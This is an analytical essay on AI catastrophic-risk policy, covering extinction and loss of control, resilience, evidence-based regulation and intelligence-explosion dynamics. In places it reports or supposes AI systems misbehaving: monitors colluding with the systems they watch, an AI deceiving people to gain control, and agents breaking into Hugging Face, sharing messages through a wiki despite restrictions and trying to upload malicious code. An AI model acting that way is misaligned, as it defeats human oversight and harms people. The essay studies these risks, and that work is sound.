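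Knowing the extremes can change which policy looks best. One rule for decisions under deep uncertainty, called minimax, ranks policies by their worst outcomes. For example, some have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The median result may be better than the warming it would offset. But if something interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly, and that could be worse than never having started. A planner who uses minimax might therefore reject the scheme, even if it looks worthwhile at the median.

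The same reasoning could apply to a government that uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This might normally work well but fail completely if the monitors cooperated with the systems they were watching. The government could learn this from the scenario before it dismissed its human inspectors, even if it didn't think the scenario was likely.

Extinction is a difficult scenario to test policies against, however. If every available policy leaves some chance of extinction, they all have the same worst outcome, so minimax can't be used to choose between them. A test also needs a specific course of events, but Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI vaguely, without the steps that would lead there from today's systems. "AI kills everyone" is much less useful to an emergency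 planner than an account of which systems fail first and who notices.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study extremes but think extremes already get too much attention. Emissions scenarios now widely considered implausible made up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Burgess et al. also warn that fear of catastrophe can support rash or despotic policies. Forecasts of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

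Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting emissions scenarios is a poor way to measure how well researchers have studied catastrophe. Very high temperatures could also result from lower emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected. On despotism, they point out that research on nuclear winter strengthened disarmament efforts. Both historical examples are real, so the effect of a frightening scenario seems to depend a good deal on who uses it and for what.

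### Getting attention, and two objections to it

Kemp and colleagues also use nuclear winter as an example of how a worst case can move people to act. In 1983, scientists suggested that smoke from burning cities could block the sun, and the idea galvanised public concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar appeal about AI, hoping governments will remember that "their voters prefer not to be dead".

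Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, find that messages about existential risk from AI have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They also find, with support from a test of messages on 1,063 people, that concern rises more when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. In the climate debate, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that talk of catastrophe can make people feel hopeless and do nothing. Kemp and colleagues concede that the evidence on fearful and hopeful messages is mixed.

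Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

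The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms didn't fall, and participants in every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

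So the simple version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination, has little support. But the experiments recorded opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether a legislature that spends a year on superintelligence neglects other laws, which is what many critics fear. Price replies that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of harm, and that decisions made now will limit later choices. He accepts that time and money are finite, so some competition between the two is unavoidable.

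The other objection is that such warnings serve the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. Sceptics note that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expected to sell shares to the public soon, and El Louadi connects the predictions of doom to a speculative financial bubble. Safety organisations also benefit, since urgency helps them raise money. The website Gizmodo made this point about Christiano's warnings, but thought it cynical to explain them by fundraising alone.

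Price replies that questioning a messenger's motives matters only if it bears on the message's credibility. That is true, and many of those who give the warning, including Russell, don't work for an AI company. Several of the policies they ask for would also stop the companies from building their most valuable products, so the warnings make little sense as advertising. But Price's reply is incomplete, because outsiders often can't check the message. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information, and said that three METR researchers had spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic, reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, and couldn't publish the results. While companies keep such information private, it is reasonable to be suspicious of what they say about their own systems, whether frightening or reassuring.

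### Could AI kill everyone?

Killing every human would be very difficult. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether AI could do it through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the findings for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, and even a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive.

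The team thought that nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone. They were more worried about pandemics, and they could not rule out extinction by disease or by deliberate heating of the planet. In either case, the AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control over physical systems, deceive people or persuade them to help, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* (2025), Vermeer thinks extinction is possible but would be extremely difficult to bring about. He calls for stronger safety measures but doesn't think the risk justifies shutting down AI research.

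These findings count against the view that a hostile AI system would quickly and almost automatically cause extinction. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because human analysts can assess only the methods they can think of. Russell compares this to asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. The warning is fair, but it makes the claim that a superintelligence could cause extinction nearly impossible to test, since no list of failed methods could count against it.

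The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, gave a more practical reply. If people lost control of AI, they would probably never regain it, so the AI would not need to hurry. Difficulties that would defeat a sudden attack would hinder a system much less if it already governed the survivors and had unlimited time.

### Losing control for good

Under that reply, the decisive event is the moment when people can no longer take back control, rather than the last death. An irreversible AI takeover might be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, since the term also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Christiano considers a takeover without mass death "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

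Much of the case for planning around extinction also applies to a permanent loss of control. People who can't overrule an AI system can't correct the mistake that put it in charge, so they get no second attempt. Parfit's argument applies too if the AI leaves people with a poor future or a very small one. Permanent loss of control is also more likely than extinction by AI alone, because an AI system could control governments and armies without finding a way to kill people in every remote settlement. RAND's findings are therefore much less reassuring about loss of control than about extinction.

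Human extinction could also begin without an attack. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are "handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy. Officials and managers could each have a good reason to let AI make one more decision, until nobody could reverse the process.

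The wider definition is harder to apply because people agree on what extinction is but disagree about which futures would waste humanity's potential. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous" and prefer measurable categories, such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population. A peaceful world in which AI makes all the important decisions would not meet that threshold, though Christiano would regard it as a disaster and some people might welcome it.

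The practical demands on planners are similar, though, because almost everything that would prevent an AI system from killing everyone has to work before the system takes control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current, safe AI. Christiano also wants developers to slow down now, until their security and governance are good enough for them to stop when it matters most.

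Someone who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone can easily decide to support such an agreement, since almost any sacrifice would be justified to prevent that. The decision is harder for someone who thinks only that this could happen, because they have to weigh the risk against the benefits that a slowdown would delay.

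## The case for general resilience and for acting on evidence

A third group thinks governments can avoid much of that trade-off. They think a country can protect itself against many AI dangers without knowing how likely the worst ones are, and without deciding who may build or use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

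Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control with institutions much like those that dealt with earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to transform society over several decades. Part of their argument is about how slowly inventions change the world, and part is about what governments should do while experts disagree. Someone can reject the first part and still accept the second.

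### Why a better model doesn't change the world at once

People often use "AI progress" to mean several things. Narayanan and Kapoor call a new method, such as the large language model, an invention. Innovation is the development of products that use it. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Inventions can arrive suddenly, but the later stages take longer because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

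Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing.

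Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI systems will have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace most workers within a year or two. It is much less reassuring about crime, because attackers don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), where their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Slow adoption also can't prevent accidents in testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, so customers' caution could not have stopped them. The 2025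 essay had attributed most of the risk to the use of AI and relatively little to its development.

### Why they distrust the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was an example. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war in the next decade is speculative in the usual sense but not in this one, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

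They put the risk that a misaligned AI system causes a catastrophe in the same class as the asteroid. If they are right, it makes sense to learn more before paying for drastic protection. But learning more is harder for AI than it was for the asteroid. The astronomers knew what to measure and had seven years before the possible impact, whereas nobody knows which experiment would settle whether future AI systems will seek power. The answer also depends on how developers choose to build those systems, so the risk is partly like that of nuclear war.

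A common way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the harm of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of preventing it. Prevention is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but not if it is 0.01%. Expert estimates of AI catastrophe can easily differ by that much, so the policy depends on which expert's estimate is used.

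Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and Christiano's point about the missing reference class supports their view. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they describe the problem as "how speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Expressing a personal judgement as a number makes it look like a measurement. But unreliable estimates don't show that the danger is small, and a government that refuses to use them still has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

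### The cost of guarding against the wrong danger

Precautions against one kind of AI future can make another kind worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation, might help contain a superintelligence. But it would also increase market concentration and leave fewer people able to use AI for defence. Making AI widely available would have the opposite effects. They favour wide availability while admitting that it could release a system that nobody can control.

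Controlling nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The danger was real, so this effort wasn't wasted, but it shows how much control can require. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI would be harder to control, because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading models within months.

Restrictions can also outlast the reason for them, or have a poor reason from the start. The US government once treated encryption software as a help to criminals. It restricted exports, proposed to require a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft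 of a bill would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Both cases support the warning about haste, but they also show that courts and legislatures can correct a mistake.

It is harder to find a clear case in which fear of extreme AI risks drew attention away from observed harms, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect in public opinion. Officials with limited time still have reason to worry about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, surveillance, inequality and job losses in particular occupations matter far more than catastrophe. A review in the legal journal Jotwell stresses that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so it offers little support for opposing regulation in general.

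The remaining drawback of precaution is that it can give governments new powers. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the expansion of FBI surveillance. As a recent warning, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The designation followed a dispute with the Department of War over controls on AI, so it is better evidence of how officials use power over AI companies than of precaution going wrong.

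For these reasons they would demand a stronger justification for a measure that acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the legislature. They don't rule out such measures. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention, and export controls on chips as a modest one.

### How resilience works in practice

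Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but this works poorly when the harm depends on what happens outside the model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password can ask for a persuasive email, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in filters that catch suspicious emails and browsers that block fake websites.

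A hospital whose network is a target for criminals using AI can start by giving them less to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to search for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before criminals do, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Software makers can help too. According to *Entries Tagged "AI"* on the blog Schneier on Security, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them. The hospital should also limit what its own AI can reach, so that a program that books appointments can't change prescriptions.

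Some attacks will get through anyway, so the hospital has to notice them. Jackson recommends recording each AI agent's actions under its own identity, as an employer does with staff, and watching for behaviour that doesn't fit its job. If the booking program starts copying patient records at night, somebody should get an alert.

Staff then have to stop the damage from spreading. A limit on how many actions an agent can take in an hour gives them time to step in. They may need to disconnect part of the network or switch off a single agent. Containing the damage is harder in a data centre, where many customers share the same machines and shutting down the whole centre could do more harm than the attack. Jackson wants operators to be able to find and stop one customer's system while leaving the others running.

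The hospital also has to recover from the attack. If technicians reconnect its systems before finding out how the attackers got in, the attackers may return. Staff can treat patients using paper records in the meantime. Fallbacks like this cost money to maintain, and a hospital that has reorganised everything around AI may no longer have one.

The hospital would take most of these steps whether the intruder was a teenager, a foreign state or an escaped AI model. Resilience is attractive under deep uncertainty mainly because the hospital doesn't need to know which attacker is most likely. The same approach can work on a larger scale. The One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes a framework by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere that divides protection into avoidance, defence and remedy. The remedy for an attack on a power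 grid is the ability to restart it from a complete shutdown. If a deepfake deceives much of the electorate, the remedy may be to hold the election again.

However, some measures that supporters call resilience are not robust. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four types of measure in Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people will stay in control of it. The last type would be a mistake if that assumption proved false.

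### Resilience as an advantage

Governments are easier to persuade to adopt safety measures when they think they will gain from them. Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems, so he expects a steady run of AI accidents, most of them far from catastrophic. Countries should then care about what AI earns them after paying for the damage from these accidents.

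He illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and the leader loses 90, for a net gain of 10. The follower loses only 85.5 and gains 14.5. If it starts five years late, its total net gain will overtake the leader's about 11 years after it starts.

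The result depends on costs staying the same and on the leader not using its five years to shut the follower out. People who worry about a decisive lead in AI expect the leader to do just that. Jackson also finds a problem that no single organisation can solve. A firm may not protect itself if it expects damage to reach it through less careful firms, and if many firms reason this way, all of them stay exposed. He suggests that businesses cooperate or governments take the lead.

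### Policy that produces evidence

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want governments to seek out evidence rather than wait for proof, and they think a law can be worth passing partly for what people will learn from it. For example, a government could encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release, and ask the testers to publish who paid them, how long they had and how much access they got. It could also require companies to tell the public about their safety practices, and set up a system for reporting harms after release, like the one the United States has for cyber incidents.

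Researchers also need legal protection. To find out whether criminals can misuse a model, a tester often has to break through its safeguards, which violates most developers' terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, a group of 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, a rule that shields people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly.

The evidence should be about marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. Restricting a model achieves little if its instructions are ones anyone can find in a library. There is a case for acting if the model helps novices complete a step they previously could not, though the best place to intervene may still be at the company that sells the materials.

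Demands for evidence can also be an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay rules on smoking, and an AI company could delay rules on AI in the same way, especially because it holds much of the relevant data. Supporters of evidence-based policy therefore also accept if-then rules, which commit to a response if specified evidence appears, but someone still has to choose that response before the most important evidence exists.

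### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still reject nonproliferation, but they have become more open to limits on access. In 2025 they wanted policymakers to reject such limits. By May 2026, they thought limits might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. They don't expect the benefit to last, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

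In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan describes existential threats as among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them, though he expects AI's effects to take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the subject at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seeking a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and people who work on AI safety. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, they describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. In their first essay, an AI agent that escapes and copies itself was only a hypothetical example.

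Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan started a research organisation called STABL in November and set out its views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected part. They also want evidence on whether AI systems could keep improving themselves. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the automation of AI research was more likely to increase gradually. They haven't abandoned that view, but they now think the question needs investigation.

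### Could resilience cope with the worst cases?

Recovering from a disaster takes people who are able and willing to do the work. Restoring a hospital requires somebody to keep the power on and pay the staff, and rerunning an election requires officials who want a fair one. If AI killed everyone or took control permanently, or if a ruler used it to make himself impossible to remove, nobody would be in a position to carry out a recovery.

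Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the good point that their defences also work earlier. They divide the path to loss of control into two steps: AI systems become capable enough to gain power, and then people can't restrain them. Many people who fear superintelligence expect the first step and try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power at all. A secure power grid is as hard for a rogue AI system to seize as for a terrorist, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can turn either of them away.

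This reply works only if the defences are ready in time and can withstand an attacker more capable than any so far. Narayanan and Kapoor find the second condition easier to accept because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people assisted by AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claims that diffusion will be slow and that control can work without alignment. If the critics are right, defences that stop criminals could fail against superintelligence, and people might not find out until it was too late to improve them.

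Some defences also take a long time to put in place. A hospital can't replace all its computer systems in a month, and a country can't build vaccine factories during the first weeks of an epidemic. Kapoor and Narayanan would agree with people who want early preparation that governments should start now, since better hospital security is worth having whether or not AI becomes dangerous. Their call to wait for evidence applies mainly to restrictions on AI companies.

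A more awkward problem is that resilience, the approach that demands the least from AI companies, demands the most from the government. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies have to work together. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that years of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have left the American government bad at this kind of work, and they call its record on resilience "underwhelming".

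They reply that the country needs a competent government for other reasons too, and that relying on restrictions would be dangerous. If one technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, the restrictions would fail and a country that had neglected resilience would be unprepared. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a much weaker one against restricting access for a few months while hospitals fix their software, as they partly accept.

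People can agree on AI policy while disagreeing about what kind of technology AI is. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

### What both camps want

Several measures appeal both to people who want to prepare early and to people who prefer to build resilience and act on evidence. The two groups support them for different reasons, but each measure is useful even if one group is wrong about the future.

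| Measure | If an extreme danger is real | If it never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety tests and practices | Outsiders may see a dangerous ability coming | Buyers and regulators learn about ordinary faults |
| Independent auditors check companies' claims | A company finds it harder to hide a loss of control | Companies have less room to exaggerate |
| The law protects good-faith researchers | More people look for deceptive behaviour | They find security flaws and bias |
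| Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA | AI-designed pathogens are harder to make | So are pathogens designed without AI |
| Hospitals and power grids improve security | A rogue system has fewer ways to gain power | Criminals do less damage |

When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026, the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or protection for researchers. Both camps in the debate over superintelligence supported all three, so their disagreement can't explain the delay.

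The two camps disagree more sharply about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong restrictions whether they would ban these models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors have partly answered this, since they want governments to be able to license exceptionally capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think such licensing could lead to permanent government control over what people may build and publish.

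## Would rapid capability gains leave time to respond?

Both camps want slow work such as hospital security to start now. A government can safely wait for evidence before starting other protections only if the first clear sign of a dangerous ability comes early enough. It must leave time to decide on a protection and put it in place before AI systems have that ability.

### How long protections take

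A new law usually takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency, but then they have to regulate something they have only begun to understand.

Vaccines can be developed more quickly. US regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and it followed years of research on related viruses. Distribution took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

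Securing computers can be slow even when a fix already exists. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, many organisations still hadn't installed it, so the WannaCry worm was able to use the flaw to spread around the world and disrupt hospitals across England. Replacing equipment that is too old to patch takes even longer.

Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards "can take years to establish". By that standard, a safeguard that works 12 months after the decision to build it would be quick.

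### How AI could speed up its own development

AI progress comes from better chips and better software, which here means everything else, including the algorithms, the training data and the way researchers run experiments. New chips depend on factories that take years to build, but a company can use an improved AI model in its own research almost immediately. An intelligence explosion could therefore start with software alone. AI systems would do more of the research and produce better AI systems, which would do the next round faster.

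The workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

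That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, but the first ones may cost far more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

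Even a huge workforce might not keep progress accelerating, because improvements get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

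Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on what researchers call the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

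### A worked example

With a given r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. So each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

To turn this into months, suppose that AI systems do all the research without duplicating each other's work, and that computing power stays fixed. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of how long software efficiency has recently taken to double. Finally, suppose that the first clear sign of danger comes with the fifth doubling, when software is 32 times as good as at the start, and the danger itself with the tenth, when it is about 1,000 times as good.

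| r | First five doublings | Next five doublings | A 12-month measure begun after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 months | 6 months | About 6 months late |
| 1 | 30 months | 30 months | Ready 18 months early |
| 0.8 | 44 months | 104 months | Ready more than 7 years early |

At r = 1.5, the government would have to begin in about month 14 to be ready in time. By then the software would have doubled only twice, first in six months and then in just under five. An official could reasonably treat that difference as noise and wait, but the measure would then come too late.

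The government can also be late even if progress doesn't accelerate after automation arrives. Eth and Davidson expect that the doubling time could fall to a month or two as soon as so many AI researchers start work. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, all the durations would shrink to a sixth. At r = 1, progress would be steady and the second five doublings would take five months, so the 12-month measure would be seven months late. At r = 0.8, they would take about 17 months, and the measure would be ready five months early. The initial speed of progress can therefore matter as much as whether it later accelerates.

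The formula can't hold forever. At r = 1.5, it implies that infinitely many doublings would take only about 29 months. Something would slow progress before then, but perhaps not before the tenth doubling.

### What the estimates of r can support

Chan and colleagues take their figures for r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

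The data are also compatible with progress that fades, since two of the 90% intervals for the three subfields (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which is a rough proxy. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Eth and Davidson first put r at about 1 to 4 but lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would push r up.

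The figure of a year and a half also depends on a generous assumption. Chan et al. average the three subfields, and in the resulting equation, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Normally the pace would less than double, because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which still leaves little time to pass a law.

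### Four things that could slow it down

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions, of which r measures only one, diminishing returns. The other three could stop an explosion even if r is above 1.

Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied computing power, and the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though it isn't clear that they do. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. But a small experiment may reveal little about a method that works only at large scale. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can make their own training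 data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and progress would then be limited by how fast people could do them. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this problem, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter. Choosing what to work on is the most likely candidate, because it takes judgement to pick the few experiments worth running from the many that are easy to think of.

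Finally, some steps take time however capable the researcher. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.5, if every doubling needed a three-month training run, the second five doublings would take 15 months instead of six, and the 12-month measure would be ready in time. Companies might avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. There is little evidence on the limits of either method.

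### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. They claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Such growth would be extraordinary, so he wants extraordinary evidence. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. In a model published in 1960, for example, the world's population reached infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

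Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, leaving discoveries that take more effort. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. AI researchers would also be left with the harder discoveries.

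Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but r already accounts for this. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles. In computer chips, ideas became much harder to find, yet each doubling of total research spending still produced several doublings in performance per dollar. Davidson has estimated that r for computer hardware was historically about 7, although he and Eth think this may be too high.

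Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a computer can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

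That last argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), so progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence in general.

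Ord also doubts the most extreme forms of explosion, because each trip round the feedback loop takes time, as when a company designs a model, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. Progress can approach infinity at a fixed date, as the simple formula implies, only if that time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks very unlikely. More plausibly, progress speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, continues for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then levels off.

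Neither Thorstad nor Ord gives governments much reason to relax. Thorstad disputes that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but he concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A few such jumps could be enough to make AI dangerous. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up, even without an intelligence explosion, would bring many of the dangers, because ten years of progress would arrive every year. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up could happen even if a tenth of the work still went at its old speed.

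### How fast progress is now

The newest measurements show that AI is doing much more of the research, but they don't yet show a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI. AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By August 2026, they were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% half a year earlier. These are the company's own figures. A model that writes most of the code may save less time than the percentage suggests, because people still have to check the work and decide what to try next.

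Another measure is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled roughly every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since. If that trend continued, AI systems could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The tasks are fairly routine, though, and Ord warns that an AI system could perform them perfectly and still lack abilities such as creativity or learning from few examples.

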